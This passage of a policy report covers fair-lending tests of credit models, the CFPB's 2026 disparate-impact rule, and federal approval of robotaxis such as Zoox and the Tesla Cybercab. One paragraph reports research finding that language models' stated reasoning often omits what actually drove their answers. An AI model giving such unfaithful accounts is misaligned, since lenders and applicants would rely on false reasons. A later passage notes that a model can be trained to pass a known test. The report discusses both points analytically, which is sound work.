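| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Total approved | 11,220 | 11,220 |
| Expected defaults among those approved | 449 (4.0%) | 460 (4.1%) |

Many lenders investigate when the ratio falls below 0.80. This benchmark comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which treated a group's hiring rate as a sign of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. No credit statute contains the figure, and a ratio of 0.81 does not guarantee a lender's legal safety.

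The ratio of approval rates can also hide large differences when most applicants succeed. Approval rates of 90 and 98 percent give a ratio of 0.92, which is close to equal, but the first group is refused five times as often. Careful testers therefore compare refusal rates too and check whether chance could explain the gap. They also compare interest rates, since a lender can approve two groups at the same rate but charge one more.

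A low ratio doesn't prove that a model is unlawful, even under the effects test. If one group has lower incomes and heavier debts, an accurate model will approve fewer of its members. The lender then has to ask whether another model could predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can search for such a model in several ways. They can drop a variable that adds little accuracy but widens the gap, then retrain the model. They can add information that helps people with thin credit files, such as a record of paying rent on time. They can also train the model to reduce both the gap and prediction errors. This produces a range of models, and the lender picks one by weighing accuracy against the gap.

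In the example, the alternative model gives loans to 90 more Black applicants and 90 fewer white applicants. At $6,000 per default, the 11 extra defaults cost the lender $66,000, or about $730 for each additional Black borrower. A difference of 11 defaults in a test of this size might also be due to chance. Regulation B never specified how much accuracy a lender had to give up, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the alternative served the lender's needs as well as the old model.

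Black and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue for a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Developers can usually build many models with nearly the same accuracy but different effects on protected groups. A lender that stops at the first accurate model may therefore cause a disparity it could have avoided with almost no loss of accuracy. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) maintains that disparate-impact analysis has led lenders to make their practices fairer and more inclusive.

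Lenders and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a negligible loss of accuracy. From 2020 to 2024 Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored the lending model of the online platform Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found alternative models that would have narrowed the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants, but it and Upstart couldn't agree on whether the alternatives' loss of accuracy was small enough to accept.

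Opponents object to the search itself. The CFPB worries in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when they write policies, and to drop policies that might have expanded credit overall. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that businesses spend millions of dollars a year analyzing the effects of neutral conduct and pass many of the costs on to customers. Supporters of testing respond that applicants aren't competing for a fixed number of loans, so a fairer model doesn't have to take credit from anyone.

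That response doesn't fit the example, where the total number of loans stays the same and 90 fewer white applicants get one. But the alternative model doesn't use race as an input and applies the same rule to everybody. The objection is strongest when developers tune a model until the groups' approval rates reach a target, and weakest when they remove a variable, like phone type above, that predicted default only because it differed between ethnic groups.

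### The Bureau's reading of the Act

The CFPB's new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under the new commentary, neutral criteria can be challenged only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait.

The Bureau bases this on the Act's wording, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. It reads that phrase as referring to the lender's reasons. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws also ban conduct that would "otherwise adversely affect" a worker or "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Bureau reads those phrases as referring to results and finds no such phrase in the credit law. When the Federal Reserve Board introduced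 the effects test in 1977, it relied solely on congressional committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to outweigh the text.

One section of the Fair Housing Act is a problem for this argument. It bans discrimination in mortgage lending and other real estate transactions "because of" race and other traits, and contains no phrase about results, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau replies that the section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also has exemptions, but the Bureau says they all protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status. This distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its view of the section so briefly that another reader could fairly reach the opposite conclusion.

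The rule leaves a gap for machine learning because a model can develop a proxy for race without anyone designing it to. Suppose a lender discovers such a proxy but keeps the model because it is profitable. In a 1979 case on constitutional equal protection, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" a harmful effect from acting merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply that distinction to credit, the lender might not be liable, and lenders would also have a reason not to look for proxies.

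Husch Blackwell reports that the Bureau, responding to industry comments, signaled that lenders may still estimate applicants' demographics and monitor outcomes for their own purposes. According to GAO's summary of the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis, the Bureau expected the rule to reduce lenders' compliance costs but acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protections or greater barriers to credit.

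Federal enforcement had already changed before the rule took effect. According to Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, the Bureau closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and terminated orders based on it. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote its June opinion at the request of the Federal Trade Commission, which had previously supported disparate-impact claims. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the commission has since stopped enforcing them. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel had informally advised the CFPB that the Act could reasonably be read to allow such claims. The office explains that courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since 2024 have looked for the single best reading.

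### National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington on May 27, 2026. The companies are BLDS, a statistical consultancy, and SolasAI, whose software helps lenders detect and reduce bias in their models. Both earn money from the testing that the rule makes less necessary.

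Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog for the financial industry, explains that the plaintiffs, in reply to the Bureau, call the same phrase, "on the basis of," effects-based language. The Supreme Court used it in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and the plaintiffs argue that Congress modeled the credit law on that approach. They add that Congress deleted draft wording that would have suggested a requirement of intent, and later twice rejected bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. They also consider the rule contrary to the Act's purpose, because lenders increasingly use automated models to decide who gets credit and at what price.

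The plaintiffs also challenge how the Bureau made the rule. They say the Bureau allowed too little time for comments, ignored important objections and failed to analyze costs and benefits properly. They also argue that Russell Vought, its acting director, had no lawful authority to lead it. If they win only on these points, the court will send the rule back to the Bureau without settling what the Act means.

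The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it has applied to lenders since July 21. According to a later post on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), both sides will seek a decision without a trial. Judge Beryl Howell's schedule makes the last brief due on January 12, 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then. The separate suit in Massachusetts federal court, which Rouzer announced in October, challenges the same changes.

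Both sides can cite case law in their favor. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act allows disparate-impact claims and two have assumed so without deciding, but none analyzed the text closely. The appeals court in Washington, which would hear an appeal in this case, has left the question open and has observed that the Act lacks the "otherwise adversely affect" wording, according to Husch Blackwell. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the plaintiffs to win in the lower courts on the meaning of the Act but to have a much harder time at the Supreme Court, given the views of its conservative majority.

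Private plaintiffs may still bring disparate-impact claims under the Act, as Husch Blackwell points out, because the courts, not the Bureau, decide what the Act means. Applicants have five years to sue, so a court or administration with a different view could later judge a model that a lender uses today.

### Housing and state law

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that the act also covers loans secured by a home and loans to repair or improve one. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognizing such claims.

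The housing law does not cover credit cards, car loans or personal loans unless they have such a link to a home. Otherwise, applicants depend largely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a decision with a disparate impact may violate state law.

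The Massachusetts attorney general applied these ideas to a model in a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general announced the settlement in July 2025, before the federal rule changed, and relied on state consumer protection law as well as federal credit law.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, the share of its former students who had defaulted. An applicant who had never missed a payment could score lower because others from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this variable disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had no green card, which the state said risked discrimination by national origin. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had sent some applicants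 inaccurate reasons for refusal.

Earnest agreed to test its models for fair lending problems, adopt written policies on its use of AI and report to the attorney general. Because the case settled, no court decided whether using college default rates was unlawful. Under the effects test, Earnest could have argued that it needed the rates because they help predict repayment, but that argument is hard to make for a company that has never looked for an alternative.

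### Reasons for a refusal

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons let an applicant correct an error, improve their finances or recognize possible discrimination.

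A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can easily find the reasons for a refusal. In one method that Regulation B's commentary describes as acceptable, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. It then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

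A complex model does not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Lenders therefore use attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the inputs, but different methods can divide the same prediction differently. Suppose a model predicts a 4 percent chance of default for a typical approved customer and 22 percent for an applicant who differs in three ways: heavy debts, a short credit history and many recent credit applications. The lender refuses anyone above 15 percent.

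| Features of the applicant | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 4% |
| Heavy debts only | 10% |
| Short history only | 5% |
| Many applications only | 5% |
| Heavy debts and short history | 11% |
| Heavy debts and many applications | 11% |
| Short history and many applications | 18% |
| All three | 22% |

Two methods of explaining the same refusal can rank the reasons differently. One method starts with the typical customer and adds just one of the refused applicant's three features. Adding heavy debts raises the risk by 6 percentage points, while adding either of the others raises it by 1, so debt is the main reason. The other method starts with the refused applicant and removes just one feature. Removing the debts lowers the risk by 4 points, while removing either of the others lowers it by 11, so debt ranks last.

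A popular compromise is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. To calculate it, the lender adds the features in every possible order and averages the increase each one causes. Short history and many applications receive 6.3 points each and heavy debts 5.3, which together account for the 18-point difference. These figures also depend on the reference customer, and would change if the lender compared the applicant with the average of all applicants instead.

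All three calculations are correct, but they lead to different advice. If the notice gives heavy debts as the main reason, the applicant may spend a year repaying them and still have a predicted risk of 18 percent, which is too high for approval. If the applicant instead stops applying for credit until the recent applications no longer count, the risk falls to 11 percent and the lender approves the loan. A lender that wants its reasons to be useful should check whether changing each stated factor would change the result.

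### What survives the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on this duty. Circular 2022-03 warned that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't just pick the closest reason from the Bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender reduces a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" may be too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of business. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents.

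Lenders no longer have the Bureau's explanation of how much detail makes a reason "specific", but their legal duty is the same. It comes from the Act and from section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which NCLC lists among the parts that the 2026 rule left unchanged. The commentary still requires lenders to give reasons that relate to factors they actually considered or scored, and to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A court could therefore reach most of the circulars' conclusions without relying on them.

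The duty to explain refusals is especially hard to meet with a language model. If a lender asks the model why it recommended a refusal, the answer will be fluent but may not describe what determined the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. A lender that copies a model's explanation into a refusal notice may therefore give the applicant a false reason.

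### Experiments with language models

A language model can often infer an applicant's race or sex from a name, an address or the wording of a letter. Researchers can test whether it uses that information by changing one detail and keeping the rest of the application the same.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) tested language models for racial discrimination. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 data and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They asked the models whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate.

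White applicants were 8.5 percent more likely to be approved than Black applicants with the same finances. At the lowest credit score, 640, approval rates were 95 percent for white applicants and under 80 percent for Black applicants. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Among the models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the largest gap, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 showed almost none.

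The rates at a score of 640 also show why a lender shouldn't rely on the adverse impact ratio alone. Dividing the lower rate, just under 80 percent, by the higher rate, 95 percent, gives a ratio close to 0.84, which passes the 0.80 benchmark. But the benchmark is meant for groups whose finances may differ. Here the finances were identical, so race caused the whole gap.

When the researchers told the model to use no bias in its decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. A lender could add such an instruction at no cost, but it may not work reliably. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a study of hiring, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in plain tests but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by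 up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., Anthropic, 2023), also found bias in that direction. It used 70 decision scenarios, including loan applications, and varied the person's age, sex and race. Without correction, Claude 2.0 tended to favor women and non-white people over a 60-year-old white man, and to disfavor people over 60. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects white applicants and men, so a lender can't assume that a bias in favor of women or minorities is legal.

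Lenders in late 2026 use newer models, so these figures don't show how biased a current model is. The experiments are more useful as a template. A lender can run several thousand of its own applications through the model under different names, with the same prompt and documents it uses for real decisions. It should repeat the test when the supplier updates the model, because the results differed widely between models and even between prompts.

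It's unclear how the government's new reading would apply to a lender whose language model gives lower scores to applicants with typically Black names. Race changes the result, which resembles disparate treatment. But the Office of Legal Counsel describes the banned conduct as making a protected trait "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision", and the loan officer may not know that race affects the scores. A lender that keeps using the model after a test reveals the problem will find it much harder to claim that it didn't know.

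## Putting an automated vehicle on the road

A vehicle maker, like a bank, checks its own product before using it. The maker must also certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover brakes, mirrors, lamps and seat belts in detail but include no test of how well software drives. A company can therefore run driverless taxis without federal approval of their driving if it leaves the unused steering wheels in place, but it may spend years getting permission to remove them.

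### Self-certification

The maker decides how to check that a vehicle meets the standards, whether by crash tests, simulation or engineering calculations. NHTSA buys some new cars each year and tests them. The agency says it also investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet the standards.

A company can build an automated vehicle by adding sensors, computers and driving software to an ordinary electric car. If it keeps the brakes, pedals and mirrors that the carmaker has already certified, and doesn't disable any required equipment, the car still meets federal safety standards. None of those standards applies to the driving software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its service on cars like these. It needs state permits, but no federal official has to approve the driving before the first ride.

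Other designs face a problem because the standards are "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They require a brake pedal, for example, even if nobody will press it. If two companies installed the same driving model, one in a car with a steering wheel that nobody touches and the other in a car without one, only the second would need NHTSA's permission. The need for permission thus depends on the vehicle's equipment, even though the quality of the driving matters far more to pedestrians.

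### Exemptions for research and demonstrations

Since 2015, carmakers that were already selling certified vehicles have been allowed to test noncompliant prototypes on public roads, as long as they don't sell them afterwards. A newer company needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant under Section 30114 of the federal transportation code for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display.

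This section of the law gives NHTSA broad discretion. The agency doesn't have to find that the prototype is as safe as a compliant vehicle, invite public comments or limit the number of vehicles. It discusses the application with the company and then sends a letter with its decision and conditions.

Until April 2025, NHTSA granted these exemptions only for imported vehicles, because its regulations covered only imports. By its own count, the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles from 2016 through 2025, for over 360 projects in 31 states. It came to see the limit to imports as a disadvantage for companies that build vehicles in the United States, and it now accepts their applications too.

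In August 2025 Zoox, which Amazon owns, became the first company to receive a demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles. Its robotaxi is a boxy shuttle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. In the approval letter, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions, many of them about how the vehicles drive:

- Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency.
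- The vehicles had to stay on approved roads, with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph around Las Vegas.
- They could not operate in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.
- Zoox had to report crashes within one business day. If a vehicle got stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help, the company had five business days to report it.
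- A monthly report had to list system failures, unplanned help from remote staff and hard braking above 0.5 g, about half the acceleration of gravity.

Zoox also could not keep any fares, so its early rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco were free. NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

Zoox's robotaxis had no steering wheel, which gave NHTSA a way to supervise their driving. For robotaxis with ordinary controls, the agency set no comparable federal limits on weather, routes or fleet size, although their operators also had to report crashes.

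### Exemptions for commercial use

To charge for rides in a noncompliant vehicle, a company needs an exemption under section 30113. Companies usually call it a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that governs applications. NHTSA must find that the application meets at least one of four conditions:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
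2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

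Applications to exempt automated vehicles have usually relied on the last three grounds. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the Vehicle Safety Act. It must publish the application, take comments and publish its reasons.

| | Self-certification | Section 30114 | Section 30113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vehicle | Meets every standard | Noncompliant prototype | Noncompliant vehicle ready for paying customers |
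| What NHTSA must decide first | Nothing | Whether the use fits a listed purpose | Whether one of four grounds applies and the public benefits |
| Public comment | No | Not required | Required |
| Limit on vehicles | None | None in the statute; NHTSA may set one | 2,500 a year, except in hardship cases |
| Duration | No limit | Set by NHTSA; one year for Zoox | Up to two years, or three for hardship; renewable |

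NHTSA has rarely granted commercial exemptions for automated vehicles. In 2020 the startup Nuro received one for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never got one, InsideEVs reports. In June 2025 NHTSA promised faster decisions. It had been trying to write conditions that would suit a vehicle for its whole life, even though the software would keep changing. It decided instead to start with limited permissions that it could adjust later.

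Even a quick exemption leaves the company dependent on NHTSA's judgment. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told an industry forum in March 2026 that "reliance on the generosity of a regulator is a poor business model", as quoted by LexBlog. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as a roadblock and that several bills in Congress would reform it.

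### Zoox

Zoox at first tried to avoid exemptions. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its robotaxi as compliant with every applicable standard. Two months later NHTSA ordered the company to explain how it had done so. In March 2023 the agency opened an audit of 64 vehicles, and its engineers inspected two of them. When NHTSA closed the audit, it disclosed that the December 2024 inspection report had listed "multiple apparent noncompliances" (NHTSA, 2025).

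Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about what the standards require of a car that no human drives. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that such a vehicle still needs certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors. Zoox then applied for the demonstration exemption, and NHTSA required it to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards. NHTSA closed the audit without a final ruling on the original certification.

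Zoox next applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA (2026) took public comments until April 10 and announced its approval on July 30. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until July 31, 2028, but it can't sell them to the public.

NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, on defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. The agency relied on the fourth ground, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. A vehicle can meet this test without some of the required equipment. For example, wipers keep the windshield clear for a driver, and the Zoox vehicle has no driver.

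This finding is limited evidence of how well the software drives. Morrison told Reuters that the Zoox vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". Carrier Management (2026), which carried the interview, reports that NHTSA required Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops and to keep all its remote operators in the United States. The agency can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

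After federal approval, Zoox still needed state and local permission to charge for rides (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). On August 5 the company said it would begin paid rides in Las Vegas the following week (Reuters, 2026, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*). By early September passengers could also book trips to and from an airport (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). Other cities will follow as Zoox meets their states' requirements.

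The exemption's cap may soon limit Amazon more than its conditions do. Funk reports that Amazon eventually hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what the exemption allows. To reach that number, Amazon would need Congress to raise the cap or NHTSA to change the standards so that the vehicle complies.

### The Tesla Cybercab

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as compliant with every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit, AQ26002, the same day. In the opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency estimated that the audit covered 1,000 vehicles and said it would examine Tesla's data and how far the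 certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

Tesla's plans explain the risk it took. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and that an exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 a year. A valid certification would not cap production, and it would also let Tesla sell the cars to private owners, which Zoox can't do.

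On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath. According to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), the order contains 21 requests, and Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million for incomplete or untruthful answers. The agency reminded Tesla that the law bars a company from certifying a vehicle if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

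One request concerns the brake standard, which states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Others concern mirrors and the requirement that turn signals switch off when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla attached a pedal for the brake test and removed it afterwards, the car that passed would differ from the one that carries passengers.

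Tesla hasn't made its reasoning public. Lambert expects it to argue that rules for human drivers were never meant for driverless cars. This is sensible as policy, since a mirror is useless if nobody in the car needs to look behind. But the brake standard has no exception for driverless cars. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that software could count as a car's "driver", yet concluded that a car without a brake pedal would need an exemption or a change to the rule. In June 2026 the agency proposed such a change, much of which would be unnecessary if the current text already exempted driverless cars.

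Tesla can reply that NHTSA presented parts of the proposal as clarifications, and that the Zoox audit ended without a ruling. No court has decided the question. Still, a company that reads "foot control" as optional has the weaker case, at least until NHTSA finishes changing the standard.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported on November 6 that Tesla had replied. The public version of the reply is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

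If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could follow Zoox and apply for an exemption. A rule that the agency announced in July makes this easier because the administrator may now decide whether an exemption includes vehicles that a company has already built, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The first 1,000 Cybercabs would fit under the annual cap, but Tesla's planned mass production would exceed it.

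Tesla may also be waiting for the standards to change. By September NHTSA was working on eight rulemakings to adapt the standards, including those on brakes, wipers, lighting and mirrors, to vehicles without manual controls. The lighting proposal was open for comment until November 25, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Agencies Pull Back Plan for Truck Speed Limiters* (2026). Once the agency finishes, a design like the Cybercab's may need no exemption. The new rules wouldn't settle whether Tesla certified its first cars lawfully, because a certificate refers to the standards in force when the maker built the car.

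The audit also would not show whether the Cybercab drives safely. On October 9 NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the allegation, which is based on three links to videos. The agency has to decide whether the petition justifies a defect investigation, and a missing brake pedal is not relevant to that decision.

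### The missing standard for driving

Most of NHTSA's current rulemakings remove or adjust requirements that make no sense without a human driver. The exception is the work on driving performance that the agency began in March 2026, which it expects to lead to one or more binding standards.

Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* links NHTSA's rulemaking to incidents in which robotaxis had trouble in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews. NHTSA plans tests of what it calls behavioral competencies, which presumably include yielding to an ambulance. According to an earlier federal agenda quoted by the law firm Sidley, the agency will also choose measures to predict and track the safety results of each competency.

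Work on the standards is at an early stage. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for them. In the meantime, the agency is updating its 2017 voluntary guidance on subjects such as remote assistance and emergency crews.

The main legal difficulty is that standards must be objective, a rule the courts have read strictly. In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a federal appeals court held that a compliance test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from measuring instruments rather than anyone's opinion. A standard such as "drives as carefully as a competent human" would fail this requirement, because two reasonable observers could watch the same turn and disagree.

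NHTSA would also have to decide how well an automated vehicle must drive. NHTSA's *AV Public Meeting 2026* (2026), the program for its March forum, warns that any threshold can look arbitrary because it depends on which human drivers and which kinds of behavior the agency uses for comparison. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so software could beat that average and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

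While this work continues, NHTSA has dropped a proposed program that could have let it examine companies' driving systems sooner. It proposed the program, AV STEP, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes AV STEP as a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Participating companies would have given the agency information about their safety processes, including an independent assessment. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, the day it proposed the brake changes. In the withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited its own reevaluation, the public comments and its progress on other projects.

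Because AV STEP would have been voluntary, companies with poor safety practices, which most need oversight, could have stayed out. But the program would have given NHTSA experience in judging driving software before the agency had to write binding rules.

### The United Nations approach

On June 24, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the United States voted for a different approach at the United Nations, where countries adopted a global technical regulation for automated driving and a companion UN regulation. China, Japan and European countries also voted in favor.

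The draft that NHTSA published for comment in January covered the driving task and the system's interactions with its users. It also required the manufacturer to run a safety management system, show that its test methods are sound, monitor vehicles after deployment and submit a safety case.

The vote doesn't make the regulation American law. Under the 1998 treaty that governs global technical regulations, a country that votes for a regulation must begin considering whether to adopt it, but may decide not to. The companion regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. That authority can read the safety case and refuse approval, whereas NHTSA doesn't approve ordinary vehicles before sale.

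A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The company starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its vehicles are safe around stopped school buses in one city. Part of its case might look like this:

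| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognizes a stopped school bus | Detection rate on thousands of images from streets that were not in the training data | Few of the images show dusk or rain |
| The vehicle stops and waits | Track tests and many simulated encounters | Simulated children behave too predictably |
| It stays safe if a sensor fails | Tests with a covered camera | Mud could cover several sensors at once |
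| The company will notice failures on the road | Vehicle logs and complaints from school districts | Nobody reports the near misses |

A reviewer can challenge any row. If the company has no good images of buses at dusk, it can collect some or keep its vehicles off school routes at dusk until it has them.

### Why a track test isn't enough

A fixed track test suits brakes because their behavior is predictable. A car that stops from 60 mph within the required distance will also do so from 55. Passing a track test gives no such assurance about a learned driving model, which may stop for a yellow bus on a sunny track and miss the same bus when a tree hides half of its lights. If ten conditions, such as lighting, distance and traffic, can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations, and a track can cover only a few of them. The company will also know the test in advance and can train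 its model to pass.

Driving on real roads gives better evidence about ordinary conditions, but serious crashes are too rare to measure quickly. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the company can be 95 percent confident that the fleet's true fatal crash rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without one to show with this confidence that its software is better.

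Zoox started its demonstration with 50 vehicles. At 50,000 miles per vehicle a year, they would take 120 years to drive 300 million miles. A fleet of 2,500 would take 2.4 years, longer than the commercial exemption lasts, and Zoox will have changed its software many times by then. Minor crashes are more common than serious ones, so a company can measure their rate much sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove that the software will avoid serious ones.

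A safety case can combine simulation to cover many unusual situations, track tests to check whether the simulation is realistic, and road data to identify situations the developers forgot. The company can also limit what it claims. A vehicle that runs only in dry weather at up to 25 mph needs a much shorter argument than one that drives anywhere.

### Who writes the case

The main objection to safety cases is that the company writes its own. It wants to conclude that the vehicle is safe enough to deploy, it chooses the evidence, and it knows far more about the software than any reviewer. A safety case with hundreds of pages of tests can seem thorough even if the company never seriously looked for reasons not to deploy.

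In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, less than two years after its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

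Self-certification also depends on the company's word, but outsiders can check it more easily. Anyone can buy a certified car and measure its stopping distance. To check a safety case, a reviewer needs the company's test results, driving logs and usually help from its engineers. If the company keeps this information secret, as Tesla has done with its answers about the Cybercab, the public can't judge whether the safety case is sound.

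An independent reviewer helps if the company can't choose one who is sure to agree and the reviewer can demand new tests. The company should also state in advance which events on the road would prove a claim wrong. If it claims that its vehicles always stop for school buses, a single verified failure should reopen that part of the case.

Regulators can combine safety cases with fixed tests. A track test with a school bus can identify vehicles that clearly aren't ready, though passing it is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. NHTSA could include such tests in a federal standard under its present powers. Requiring a convincing safety case would be harder, because someone would have to judge whether the argument is convincing, and the 1972 decision rules out human judgment in compliance tests.

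## Changing a model already in use

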